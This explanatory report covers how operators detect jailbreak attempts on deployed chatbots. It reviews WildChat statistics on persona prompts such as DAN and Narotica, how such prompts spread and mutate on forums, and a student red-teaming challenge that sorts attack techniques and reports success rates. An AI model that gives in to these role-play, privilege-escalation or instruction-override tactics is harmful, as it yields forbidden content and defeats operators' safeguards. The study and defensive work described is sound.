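# Detecting jailbreak attempts in deployed language models

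## What a jailbreak attempt is and where it can be stopped

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models on very large amounts of text, train them further to hold a conversation, and then deploy them as public chatbots or as components that other businesses build into their own software. The companies also set safety rules, such as that a model should not help someone make a chemical weapon. Some users write messages meant to get a model to break these rules, which is commonly called jailbreaking.

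### How a chatbot handles a message

A user's message is only part of what the model receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats the input as a list of messages, each labeled by source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the business that built the application, and user messages from the person at the keyboard. The list also includes the model's own earlier replies, labeled "assistant", and the output of any tool the model has called, such as a web search. People usually call the standing instructions at the top of the list the system prompt, whoever wrote them. A bank's system prompt might tell the model to answer questions about accounts and keep its answers short. Users normally do not see the system prompt and may not know it exists.

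When the user presses "send", the software adds the new message to the conversation so far and passes all of it, or as much as fits, to the model. The model generates a reply, the software displays it, and the operator (the company running the service) usually stores the exchange with the time and the account it came from. A collection of these records is called a production log. It contains what real people typed, rather than prompts researchers wrote for a test.

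The labels also determine how much authority each message has. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages and user messages. Quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. (In October 2026 the company announced, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganised the document around five underlying values.) A user cannot change the label on a message, because the application sets it. But the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, identifies as the source of many of these systems' security weaknesses. The model learned the ranking in training and does not always follow it.

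### What counts as an attempt

A jailbreak attempt is a message or conversation meant to make a model produce something its safety rules forbid, whether or not it succeeds. The definition has to include whole conversations because some users move towards the forbidden content over several turns, each of which looks harmless.

Many attempts rely on role manipulation, which changes who the model is told it is, or who the user claims to be, so that a forbidden request seems allowed. A persona prompt tells the model to play a character not bound by its rules. An authorisation claim is an unverified statement that the user is allowed to do what they ask, for example that they own the computer system they want to attack. Neither changes the message's role label, so someone who types that they are the developer has still sent a user message.

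A jailbreak attempt comes from the user. It can overlap with what NIST calls direct prompt injection, in which the user types instructions meant to override the operator's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants hostile text in a document or web page that the model will read, and the victim is often the user.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak formally in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T* to it, and sends the result, *T(P)*, to the model, which returns a reply *R = M(T(P))*. A judge, in practice often another model, then compares *R* with *P*, and the jailbreak succeeds if the reply fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge does not look at *T(P)* because the rewording may have changed the request beyond recognition. An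 attack therefore fails if the model adopts a persona for three paragraphs but provides nothing the attacker wanted.

This formula is narrower than the definition above in one respect. An undisguised request for something forbidden involves no transformation, so Xu and colleagues would not call it a jailbreak. It is still an attempt under the broader definition, though an easy one to refuse.

### Three ways of counting

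Definitions of jailbreaking mostly depend on the user's intent to get around the rules. Intent is hard to count in a log of strangers' conversations, so researchers count three different things instead.

Some papers identify jailbreak attempts by the user's intent. In *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), annotators read real queries to a chatbot and marked those in which the user was trying to use seemingly harmless text to trick it into producing toxic content.

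Some researchers identify jailbreak attempts by the techniques in the prompt. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) labels each conversation with the techniques it contains, such as impersonation or persuasion, and argues that labels based on harm reveal little about how a user steers a model step by step. A cruder method is to search for known jailbreak prompts. *WildChat* (2024), which presents a collection of ChatGPT conversations, reports how often people used the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in its logs.

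A definition can also ignore both and depend only on whether the result is harmful. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) define jailbreaking as any conversation that ends in harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, "regardless of user intent". They argue that intent is hard to measure reliably in real data, and that the potential for harm lies in what the model wrote.

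Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene in which a chemist explains how to make a poison. The novelist only wants a convincing scene, but the model writes a recipe that would work. A definition based on the user's intent would not count this as a jailbreak. Definitions based on technique or result would, because wrapping a dangerous request in fiction is a standard jailbreak method and the model produced a working recipe. If the model had declined to give the recipe, only the definition based on technique would count the request as a jailbreak.

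In practice the counts differ even more than that, because researchers often have to count a stand-in for what they want to measure. Annotators have to infer intent from the text, and Lin and colleagues worked from the opening message alone. Creo and colleagues use software to score both sides of the conversation for toxicity. They record a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the model's side score above a threshold, an unsuccessful one if only the user's side does, and a normal conversation otherwise. By that rule a polite request for something dangerous is normal even when the model complies, which is hard to reconcile with their own definition. The novelist's poison recipe would probably be classed as normal too. Two figures for "the share of conversations that are jailbreaks" may therefore measure very different things.

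### Where an operator can stop an attempt

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. The model is well placed to judge a message because it has the operator's instructions and the conversation so far, and it has to work out what a request means in order to answer it. A request in an unusual encoding may get past a simple filter, but a model that can answer it has in some sense decoded it. However, the attacker is talking to the same system that has to refuse. NIST describes a class of attacks, including role-play, that set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The model also normally works from one conversation at a time, so its input doesn't show whether the same person tried twenty other wordings yesterday.

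A business that rents a model through a programming interface usually has no access to the model's internals. Xu and colleagues call such a business a black-box defender. It can still filter or modify the model's inputs and outputs.

A jailbreak attempt can be stopped before or during the response by a classifier, a separate model that scores a prompt, a response or both as harmful or harmless. A classifier that reads only the prompt can block it before the protected model responds, but has to predict from the request alone whether the answer would be harmful. One that reads only the response can assess the actual answer, but may not be able to interpret it without the question. For example, "yes, the second one, but double the amount" could refer to a cake or a nerve agent. An exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++*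 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that assesses the prompt first and then checks the reply in small batches as the model generates it, so it can cut off an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

The classifier has an advantage over the model partly because it can read the answer, which does not yet exist when the model has to decide whether to begin. It also has a narrower job, since it doesn't have to be helpful or stay in character. But NIST warns that attackers can fool detection systems too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. A probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations instead of the text, gives the operator a different kind of evidence.

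Operators can still respond to a jailbreak attempt after the model has replied. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five types by where they act, and the last is a filter on the finished reply. NIST also includes what operators do with their logs. Reviewers or their software can compare conversations, which neither the model nor a classifier reading one exchange can do. They may find the same odd paragraph arriving from forty accounts, or one account rewording a refused request until something works. A user's claim to be authorised is less believable if the same user has claimed to own six unrelated companies in a week. The operator can then ban the account, ask for proof of identity, or repair the weakness. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions combining classifiers with this kind of review by watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigating them,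 and updating the classifiers if they turn out to have a weakness. Review after the reply can't undo an attempt that worked, because the user already has the answer.

All of these can also cause wrongful refusals, in which the operator's system blocks or declines a legitimate request, or the operator suspends a customer who did nothing wrong. They also differ in cost. Refusal training is expensive up front and must be repeated for each model, but it adds little to the price of a reply, whereas a classifier takes extra computing on every message it checks. Operators can and do use several at once.

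### Measuring how well detection works

Five measures common in this field can all be defined with one invented example. Suppose human reviewers label 1,000 messages and find 100 jailbreak attempts and 900 harmless messages. A classifier blocked 90 of these messages, of which 81 were attempts and 9 were harmless. The other 19 attempts reached the model, which refused 15 and answered 4 with the forbidden content.

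| Measure | Definition | In this set |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of real attempts that the detector catches | 81 of 100, or 81% |
| Precision | share of the detector's alarms that are real attempts | 81 of 90, or 90% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless messages that the detector wrongly flags | 9 of 900, or 1% |
| Flag rate | share of all traffic that the detector blocks, rightly or wrongly | 90 of 1,000, or 9% |
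| Attack success rate | share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content | 4 of 100, or 4% |

A classifier produces a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more jailbreak attempts but also blocks more harmless messages.

Precision depends heavily on how common attempts are. One message in ten would be a very high share for a public chatbot. If the same 100 attempts were spread through 100,000 messages, the same classifier would still catch 81 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, which is 999 false alarms. Precision would drop from 90% to 7.5%, while recall and the false positive rate would stay the same. A detector can therefore have high precision on a test set full of attacks and still produce mostly false alarms on ordinary traffic.

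The flag rate in that larger set is 1.08%, close to the false positive rate of 1%. When nearly all messages are harmless, the flag rate is a slightly high estimate of the false positive rate. It needs no labels, which is useful because nobody can label all of a large service's traffic by hand. Cunningham and colleagues report the flag rate for live traffic, though they sometimes call it the refusal rate. To calculate recall, someone has to decide what counts as an attempt and find the attempts that the detector missed. The total number of attempts, which is the denominator of recall, therefore depends on whether an attempt is defined by intent, technique or result.

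Attack success rate measures the classifier and model together. Suppose the model would have refused 70 of the 100 attempts without the classifier. The attack success rate would then have been 30%, and the classifier lowered it to 4%. Of the 81 attempts the classifier blocked, 55 would have failed anyway.

Researchers often measure attack success rates by red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. The rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. Xu and colleagues object to relying on it alone, partly because an attack with a high rate may not work consistently when repeated. A low rate can also mislead. If 4% of attempts succeed, the successes might be unrelated flukes, or they might all come from one universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain. Anyone who has such a jailbreak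 can keep using it. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, a user who tried 50 times would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true probability could be well above or below that, but a reviewer can also find 50 attempts from one account in a log.

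## Persona prompts in the logs of a public ChatGPT service

Chatbot companies rarely publish their production logs, so much of the public evidence on how ordinary users attempt jailbreaks comes from a service that researchers ran themselves. From April 2023 to May 2024, Zhao and colleagues, who created the WildChat collection, offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public web page. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers record and publish their conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that they had to agree twice. The researchers collected about one million conversations containing more than 2.5 million turns, where a turn is one message and its reply.

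These terms affected who used the site. Because it asked for no name, people had a reason to prefer it if they wanted explicit stories or feared that OpenAI would close their accounts. A lawyer might avoid pasting in a client's contract because strangers would be able to read it. WildChat therefore probably contains a larger share of jailbreak attempts than OpenAI's own traffic did at the time, though only OpenAI could measure the difference.

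A small number of people also wrote much of WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind, but cites a comparison in which heavy users dominated it more than they did a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), a study of when models choose to end a conversation, found 728 WildChat conversations about fish killed by flatulence, probably all from one person.

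### The seven prompts

Zhao and colleagues give figures for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in the logs. Judging by their names, most are persona prompts, and several are for sexual content. The best known is Do Anything Now (DAN).

| Prompt | Occurrences | Users | Occurrences per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83% |
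| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16% |
| All seven | 9,845 | at most 1,297 | at least 7.6 | about 52% |

The total number of users is a maximum because the same person may have tried several prompts.

Hundreds of people sent the same few texts, so they must have copied them from somewhere. Many used them repeatedly. DAN had the most users, but they averaged fewer than five uses each. The 211 users of Narotica averaged 18.5 and produced 40% of all the occurrences in the table. A persona prompt affects only the conversation it appears in, so anyone who likes the results has to paste it into each new conversation. One or two people who used a prompt hundreds of times may also have raised the averages. The service had no accounts,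 so a "user" here is in practice an internet address, which several people can share and one person can change.

It is unclear from the paper whether the 9,845 occurrences are turns or whole conversations. The seven prompts appeared in about 1% of conversations if each occurrence is a conversation, or about 0.4% of turns if each is a turn. Neither figure includes people who used other prompts or wrote their own.

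### What counted as success

The overall success rate, weighted by how often people used each prompt, is 52%. DAN lowers the average, and the other six prompts together reach 63%. A reply counts as a success if a toxicity filter flagged it, whether or not the user got what they asked for.

Of the user turns that the filter flagged in WildChat, 88.51% were sexual. The filter is a tolerable test for Narotica, because an explicit story is presumably both what the user wanted and what the filter recognises. It is a poor test for a prompt that people use to ask about anything, because a dangerous answer need not contain toxic language.

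Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured both success and toxicity in *Do Anything Now*, a study of jailbreak prompts shared online. They combined prompts from 11 families with 390 forbidden questions and counted a success only if the reply answered the question. Against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average. Yet a toxicity filter flagged only 0.01% of the replies to the original DAN family, compared with over 22% for a family that demands swearing in every sentence. DAN's 15.83% in WildChat is therefore a poor measure of how often it worked. People may also have asked DAN for harmless things, and toxic replies became rarer after OpenAI updated the model in June 2023.

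A toxic reply is not good evidence of a jailbreak either. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) needed harmless messages to train a detector and took about 19,700 from WildChat. To remove any hidden jailbreaks, they ran the messages through another model, Mistral, and read the 1,200 that produced a toxic reply. Only 54 of these (4.5%) were jailbreaks. They counted only reusable jailbreaks that work with any harmful request, so a one-off explicit story would not have qualified.

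### Where the prompts came from

Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreak prompts, relying mostly on users' own tags, such as "jailbreak". Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

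Piet and colleagues still found the labels too loose for training a detector. They reviewed 2,674 entries from the released data (more than 1,405, apparently because reposts count separately) and kept only 938. Of the rest, 1,036 came from the website FlowGPT. These were mostly long role-play stories written to get explicit content, and they could not be used with any other request. So the sexual use that dominates WildChat's table was also common where people traded prompts.

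Shen and colleagues looked for versions of the same prompt by measuring the edit distance between every pair, which is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked two prompts if they scored above 0.5. On the usual scale, two prompts of 2,000 characters score 0.5 if they are 1,000 edits apart, so linked prompts could differ a good deal. Even so, only 0.457% of the pairs passed, or about 4,500 out of 986,000. The researchers then used an algorithm that finds clusters with many links inside and few between them to sort the prompts into 131 "communities" of similar texts. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the number does not depend much on the choice of algorithm.

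The earliest large community consists of the original DAN prompt and its close variants, and first appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023. Its prompts average 426 tokens (words or pieces of words) and mostly repeat that the character can ignore the rules. Prompts in a later community average 934 tokens. They add a story in which the developers have switched on a special mode, and a reason why the model would have no information about it. WildChat's table also includes a prompt named "Alphabreak", a word that is among the most typical of a community the study calls "Anarchy".

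About nine in ten communities contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these smaller communities involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people passed on the prompts that worked and dropped the rest, but their own tests only weakly support this. Prompts from the smaller communities succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the larger ones, and 16 of the 129 tested from the smaller communities succeeded more than 95% of the time. Part of the difference in lifespan also comes from how it is measured. A community's lifespan is the time between its first and last posts, so communities with more posts tend to cover a longer period. These dates also don't show when people stopped using a prompt, since anyone can save one and keep pasting it.

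Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user posted 36 prompts over 250 days. New prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The Anarchy prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because Discord users had asked one another not to post them where they might be detected.

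### Matching messages against known prompts

If thousands of attempts reuse the same text, the simplest way for the operator to detect them is to store known jailbreak prompts and compare each new message with them. The software has to look for the persona prompt within the message, because matching whole messages works poorly when the attached request changes. For example, it can store every run of twelve words in the known prompts and check whether a new message contains several of them.

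The jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, and two people will not write the same few hundred words by chance, so a long match is very good evidence of copying. A list containing WildChat's seven prompts should have caught most of the 9,845 occurrences. False alarms would mainly come from people who pasted a prompt for another reason, such as a researcher asking how it works.

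Much harmless traffic is repetitive, so repetition alone is not enough to identify jailbreak attempts. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes cleaning a later, larger release of WildChat, from which its creators had already removed the toxic conversations. A filter for repeated seven-word sequences discarded 768,835 of the remaining 1,016,665 English conversations, or 76%. Single keywords are not enough either. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found that the most common keyword in jailbreak prompts was "chatgpt", which also appears in harmless ones. The list also included "Dan", a common first name.

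OpenAI seems to have tried something like recognizing known prompts in late 2023. When Shen and colleagues tested the November version of GPT-3.5, their main set of prompts succeeded only 10.3% of the time, down from 67.1% with the June version. The model still answered about 41% of the forbidden questions when they came without a jailbreak prompt, as both earlier versions had, so it had not become stricter in general. But it refused to answer even "what is the result of 1 + 1" when one of the old prompts came with it, which means it was reacting to the persona prompt and not to the request. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard.

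Small changes to the prompts weakened the new model's resistance. The most successful prompt worked 47.7% of the time in its original wording, 60% after machine translation into Chinese and back, up to 71.4% after another model reworded it, and 85.7% with typos in a tenth of its words. A text matcher would probably have handled the typos better. If the typos are random, about 28% of twelve-word runs survive, which is enough to find a match in a prompt several hundred words long. Rewording is harder to catch because it can change nearly every run while keeping the character and the instructions.

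Checking messages against a list of known jailbreak prompts also requires a complete list, which nobody has. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes a tool that helps analysts search chat logs for messages similar to reported jailbreak prompts. One expert testing the tool found a prompt that an earlier paper had documented but the tool's reference collection lacked. Another found an attempt spread over several turns that resembled known prompts without sharing any long passage with them. Prompts that people keep off public sites, as the Discord users did, will take longer to reach any list.

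A trained classifier can recognise prompts that are similar but not identical to those in its training data, but it goes out of date. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of data from early 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over that period. They then retrained it every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, and the retrained classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. This result is less impressive than it looks because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset are random draws from only 76 prompts, each with a different harmful request attached, so many of the same texts will have appeared repeatedly. The test also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

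To catch prompts unlike anything in the training data, Piet and colleagues tried a method that ignores the wording. When a message produces a toxic reply, their software cuts out the request, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and checks whether the rest of the message gets a model to answer them. The method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, but it caught some new kinds of attack that the classifier did not. It takes too much computation to run on every message, and it starts only after the model has replied.

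### Persona prompts in 2025 and 2026

The table describes two models that OpenAI has long since replaced, so its success rates are out of date. The public logs now cover newer models too. In the later WildChat release, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90% of the conversations left after the removal of toxic ones, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The removed conversations number 1.54 million out of 4.74 million, about a third. As with the original table, a toxicity label does not show how many of them involved a jailbreak.

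*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), which also cleaned this release, reports many first messages in which users had pasted a conversation history or worked examples to get around the service's restrictions. Some of these users may only have wanted to use the free service in ways its web page did not allow. The study also filtered out everything that mentioned four characters from one video game, because a single user had written so much about them. Neither study counts persona prompts.

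Forum research shows that old prompts are still in circulation. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, which covers forums, Telegram channels and code repositories from July 2025 to July 2026, mentions a criminal forum post that has advertised a free jailbreak prompt since 2023. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found no notable discussion of complex adversarial prompting, which it attributes to low technical skill. It quotes a forum user who was still recommending a jailbreak in the second quarter of 2026 because it worked for most prompts. In a red-teaming challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues analysed in 2025, role play was the most common technique in attacks that combined several.

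Stevens also describes people experimenting with software that disguises prompts, retries them after a refusal and tests them on several models. Stevens works for a company that sells threat intelligence, and so has some reason to emphasise new dangers. But if such tools become common, they will make matching less useful, because they can reword the prompt for every attempt.

Defenders have lost some of the places where they could collect prompts. JailbreakChat, one of the three websites in the 2023 study, is no longer maintained. Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the source of 225 of the study's prompts, in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). People who want sexual role-play may also no longer need a jailbreak. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings on underground forums that together mentioned 61 "uncensored" models, which do not refuse requests. The advertised uses included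 erotic role-play.

People also jailbreak chatbots for reasons other than sexual content. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which users who gave only one reason for jailbreaking a chatbot split almost evenly between entertainment, testing its limits and looking for specific information. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 prompts from social chatbot conversations that users had posted on a Korean forum. Some of those users wanted sexual conversations and others were trying to "tame" the bot.

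Even an innocent persona can make a model easier to jailbreak. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested ordinary role prompts from a popular public collection. Shen and colleagues had searched the same collection in 2023 and found only two jailbreak prompts out of 166. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the success rate of jailbreak attempts by 50 percentage points, while telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. The wording of the roles did not obviously explain the differences. An operator could not reasonably block the philosophy tutor prompt, because students have good reasons to use it.

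## A red-teaming challenge that sorted jailbreaks into families

Giarrusso and colleagues ran a red-teaming challenge at Sapienza University of Rome in which 48 students on a master's course in AI and robotics each had two hours to attack a chatbot. Because the students had been asked to jailbreak the model, the researchers didn't have to guess who was trying to, as they would with a production log.

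The chatbot was Minerva-7B, a small model that the university's language-processing group developed for Italian and English. The students wrote mostly in Italian and worked on nine tasks. In three, they had to make the model show gender bias, show ethnic bias, or violate someone's privacy. In another three, they had to obtain information that could cause physical harm, information that could cause other harm, or made-up facts. For the last three, the researchers added prohibitions to the system prompt, and the students had to get around an arbitrary restriction, extract a secret word, or make the model reveal parts of the prompt.

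The students produced 1,364 dialogues, about 28 each, and 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled every dialogue by hand with all the techniques it contained. They took their categories from earlier research and refined them using the dialogues, ending up with 50 techniques in seven families. They do not report how often annotators agreed or how they decided that an attack had succeeded.

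### Families that change who the model or the user is

In the largest family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, the user puts the request inside a role or a story. The user might tell the model to play a particular kind of person, an AI without rules, or two characters who take turns speaking. The family also covers jokes, games, and requests that the user presents as part of research or training.

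Asking a model to play a role is a weak sign of a jailbreak attempt. Language learners ask for a waiter to practise on, job applicants ask for a tough interviewer, and many businesses give their chatbot a personality in the system prompt. A better sign is a role that comes with instructions about rules, such as saying that the character has none or must never refuse. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* found that jailbreak prompts tend to mention OpenAI and sometimes ethics, and suggests treating talk about the developer and its aims as a warning sign. Doing so would also flag people complaining about a refusal and students writing essays on AI policy.

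A story without a rule-free character doesn't contain this clue. The detector has to judge whether the user wants more technical detail than the story needs, and thriller writers often want a lot of detail. Length can also hide the request. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its safety classifier missed some harmful prompts inside elaborate fictional narratives or role-play personas, which seemed to dilute the signal of harm.

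In privilege escalation, the user claims to be an administrator, or claims that the model is in a special mode or has already lost its restrictions. Giarrusso and colleagues also include messages in capital letters, because these imitate commands. A detector can flag any message labelled as the user's that claims a developer's authority, but some of these will come from developers testing their own product in the ordinary chat window. Programmers also ask about administrator commands, such as "sudo" on Linux, and many people type in capitals.

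Persuasion covers arguments, emotional appeals, urgency, threats, repetition and appeals to authority, in which the user cites an expert or institution to make the request seem legitimate. A detector could look for a credential or a crisis followed by the request it is supposed to justify. Honest people also write this way, because their job or situation affects the answer they need. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, but a thief could send the same message.

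The taxonomy has no single family for authorisation claims. A user who claims permission to attack a system might be citing an authority (persuasion), describing an official exercise (impersonation and fictional scenarios) or claiming to be the administrator (privilege escalation). An operator counting such claims would have to search all three families.

### Families that change the request

Goal-conflicting attacks tell the model to do something that competes with its rules, such as ignore earlier instructions, never refuse, or begin its answer with a set phrase. A detector can look for instructions about how to answer, but people also give these for harmless reasons, for example when they are tired of apologies or want a letter to open in a certain way.

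Cognitive overload attacks bury the request in distracting material, split it into pieces or turn it into a mathematical problem. Encoding and obfuscation attacks change the spelling, language or format so that filters do not recognise the words. Detectors can look for irrelevant filler or unusual characters, but harmless prompts can also contain long documents, code and text full of typos.

The last family is called "data poisoning," which usually means corrupting a model's training data. Giarrusso and colleagues use the term for manipulating the conversation through false premises, invented examples of the model complying, or requests that become gradually more harmful. A detector needs the whole conversation to identify this escalation and must distinguish it from the way ordinary conversations become more specific as they go on.

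### The most used and the most successful techniques

The table lists the families by how often the students used them. It also includes direct requests, which used no technique, and automated attacks, in which students pasted trigger phrases that earlier researchers had found by computer search. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with each result.

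| Family | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% | 13–18% |
| Goal-conflicting attacks | 624 | 74 | 11.9% | 10–15% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% | 10–18% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% | 11–19% |
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% | 13–23% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% | 6–15% |
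| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% | 6–19% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% | 3–13% |
| Automated attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% | 14–37% |

Impersonation appeared in 51% of the dialogues and produced the most successes, mainly because students used it so much. Automated attacks and data poisoning had higher success rates. Students presumably chose techniques they had heard of or found easy to write, and had little time to learn what worked on Minerva. Role play alone appeared in 331 dialogues, and in 240 of those the role was an imaginary AI.

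The tasks also differed in difficulty. In the published version of the paper, Giarrusso and colleagues report that 48% of attempts to get around the arbitrary restriction succeeded. More than half of all the successes (94 of 185) came from that task and the two others involving the system prompt. The table does not correct for these differences, so a technique that students happened to use on an easy task will look more effective than it is.

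The differences between the seven families could easily be due to chance. All seven intervals contain 13.8%, the average success rate for dialogues that used any of these families. The uncertainty is greater than the intervals show, because they treat the dialogues as independent when only 48 people wrote them. The project's web page analyses a slightly larger set of 1,398 dialogues, in which persuasion (17.1%) ranks just ahead of data poisoning (16.9%). The page also reports results for four selected tasks, but these are hard to reconcile with those for the full set, because the overall success rate rises to 19.5% while the rates for six of the seven families fall.

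Data poisoning leads because of one technique, gradual escalation, which succeeded in 12 of 36 dialogues when used on its own. The rest of the family succeeded in 22 of 162, or 13.6%, the same as the average for the whole challenge. Some of the most striking results come from even smaller groups. The Do Anything Now prompts familiar from WildChat worked 7 times out of 22, and the best pair of techniques worked 6 times out of 20. The true rate for either could be anywhere from about 15% to just over 50%.

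Dialogues that used the seven families averaged 1.9 family labels each, and so did the successful ones. At the level of families, this gives little support to Giarrusso and colleagues' suggestion that people combine techniques to make attacks more effective. Using some technique does seem to have been better than using none, since direct requests succeeded only 6.4% of the time.

The taxonomy grew out of a much simpler one. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorted 78 prompts from the website JailbreakChat into three overlapping types. Pretending, which includes role play, appeared in 97% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18%, and attention shifting, which disguises the request as another task such as continuing a text, in 6%. Pretending probably dominated because the website collected reusable templates, and a character is easy to reuse with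 any question. The students in Rome were writing for particular tasks over several turns, which leaves more room for persuasion and gradual escalation. Liu and colleagues also found that privilege escalation prompts that combined several techniques were more likely to succeed, whereas in Rome privilege escalation did slightly worse than average.

### Giving a detector the taxonomy

Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether the taxonomy helps a model recognise jailbreak attempts. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the detector and tested it on 91 successful dialogues, leaving out the tasks involving the system prompt because malicious intent is harder to judge there. They gave GPT-5 only the user's messages and asked it to name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign", once without the taxonomy and once with it in the instructions.

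GPT-5 caught 60 of the 91 attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. It caught 13 attempts only with the taxonomy and 2 only without it, and missed 18 both times. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The largest gain, 29.4 percentage points, was on attempts to make the model state false things. But the researchers had refined the taxonomy using these same dialogues, so it may help less with new ones.

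The test also included no harmless dialogues, so a program that answered "jailbreak" every time would have caught all 91. Reading a list of 50 attack techniques may make a model more likely to label any dialogue a jailbreak, and this experiment cannot distinguish that from better recognition. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks because false alarms only block harmless prompts. That is less reassuring on a service where attempts are so rare that most alarms may be false.

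GPT-5 was much worse at identifying the techniques. In a second test, it read both sides of each dialogue up to the final reply and had to list the techniques that were about to work. It found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the more specific second-level techniques, the taxonomy raised its score from 14% to 20%. An operator could use such a detector to flag jailbreak attempts, but not to keep reliable statistics on which techniques people use.

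### Role-play prompts written by a model

In *Detection, Creation, and Evaluation of Role-Play based Jailbreak Attacks*, Johnson and Kagal of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to build a detector only for role-play jailbreaks. They knew of about 75 such prompts, too few to train a detector, so they had GPT-3.5 write more. They tested each new prompt with 15 to 20 harmful requests. If any reply was jailbroken, they labelled the prompt successful and added it to the examples that GPT-3.5 could imitate.

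This required a way to judge thousands of replies automatically, and they compared four.

| Method for judging replies | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Asking a language model | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa, a small language model trained on 9,000 examples | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Statistical boundary between groups of similar replies | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

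The keyword matcher counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as jailbroken, and it recognised only 2% of the jailbroken replies. The scores imply that roughly a quarter of the replies were jailbroken, so a program that labelled every reply safe would have been slightly more accurate than the matcher. Johnson and Kagal do not explain the failure, but the matcher must have found refusal phrases in nearly all the jailbroken replies. This may be because some persona prompts ask for two answers, one in the model's normal voice and one in character, and the first can be a refusal even when the second is not.

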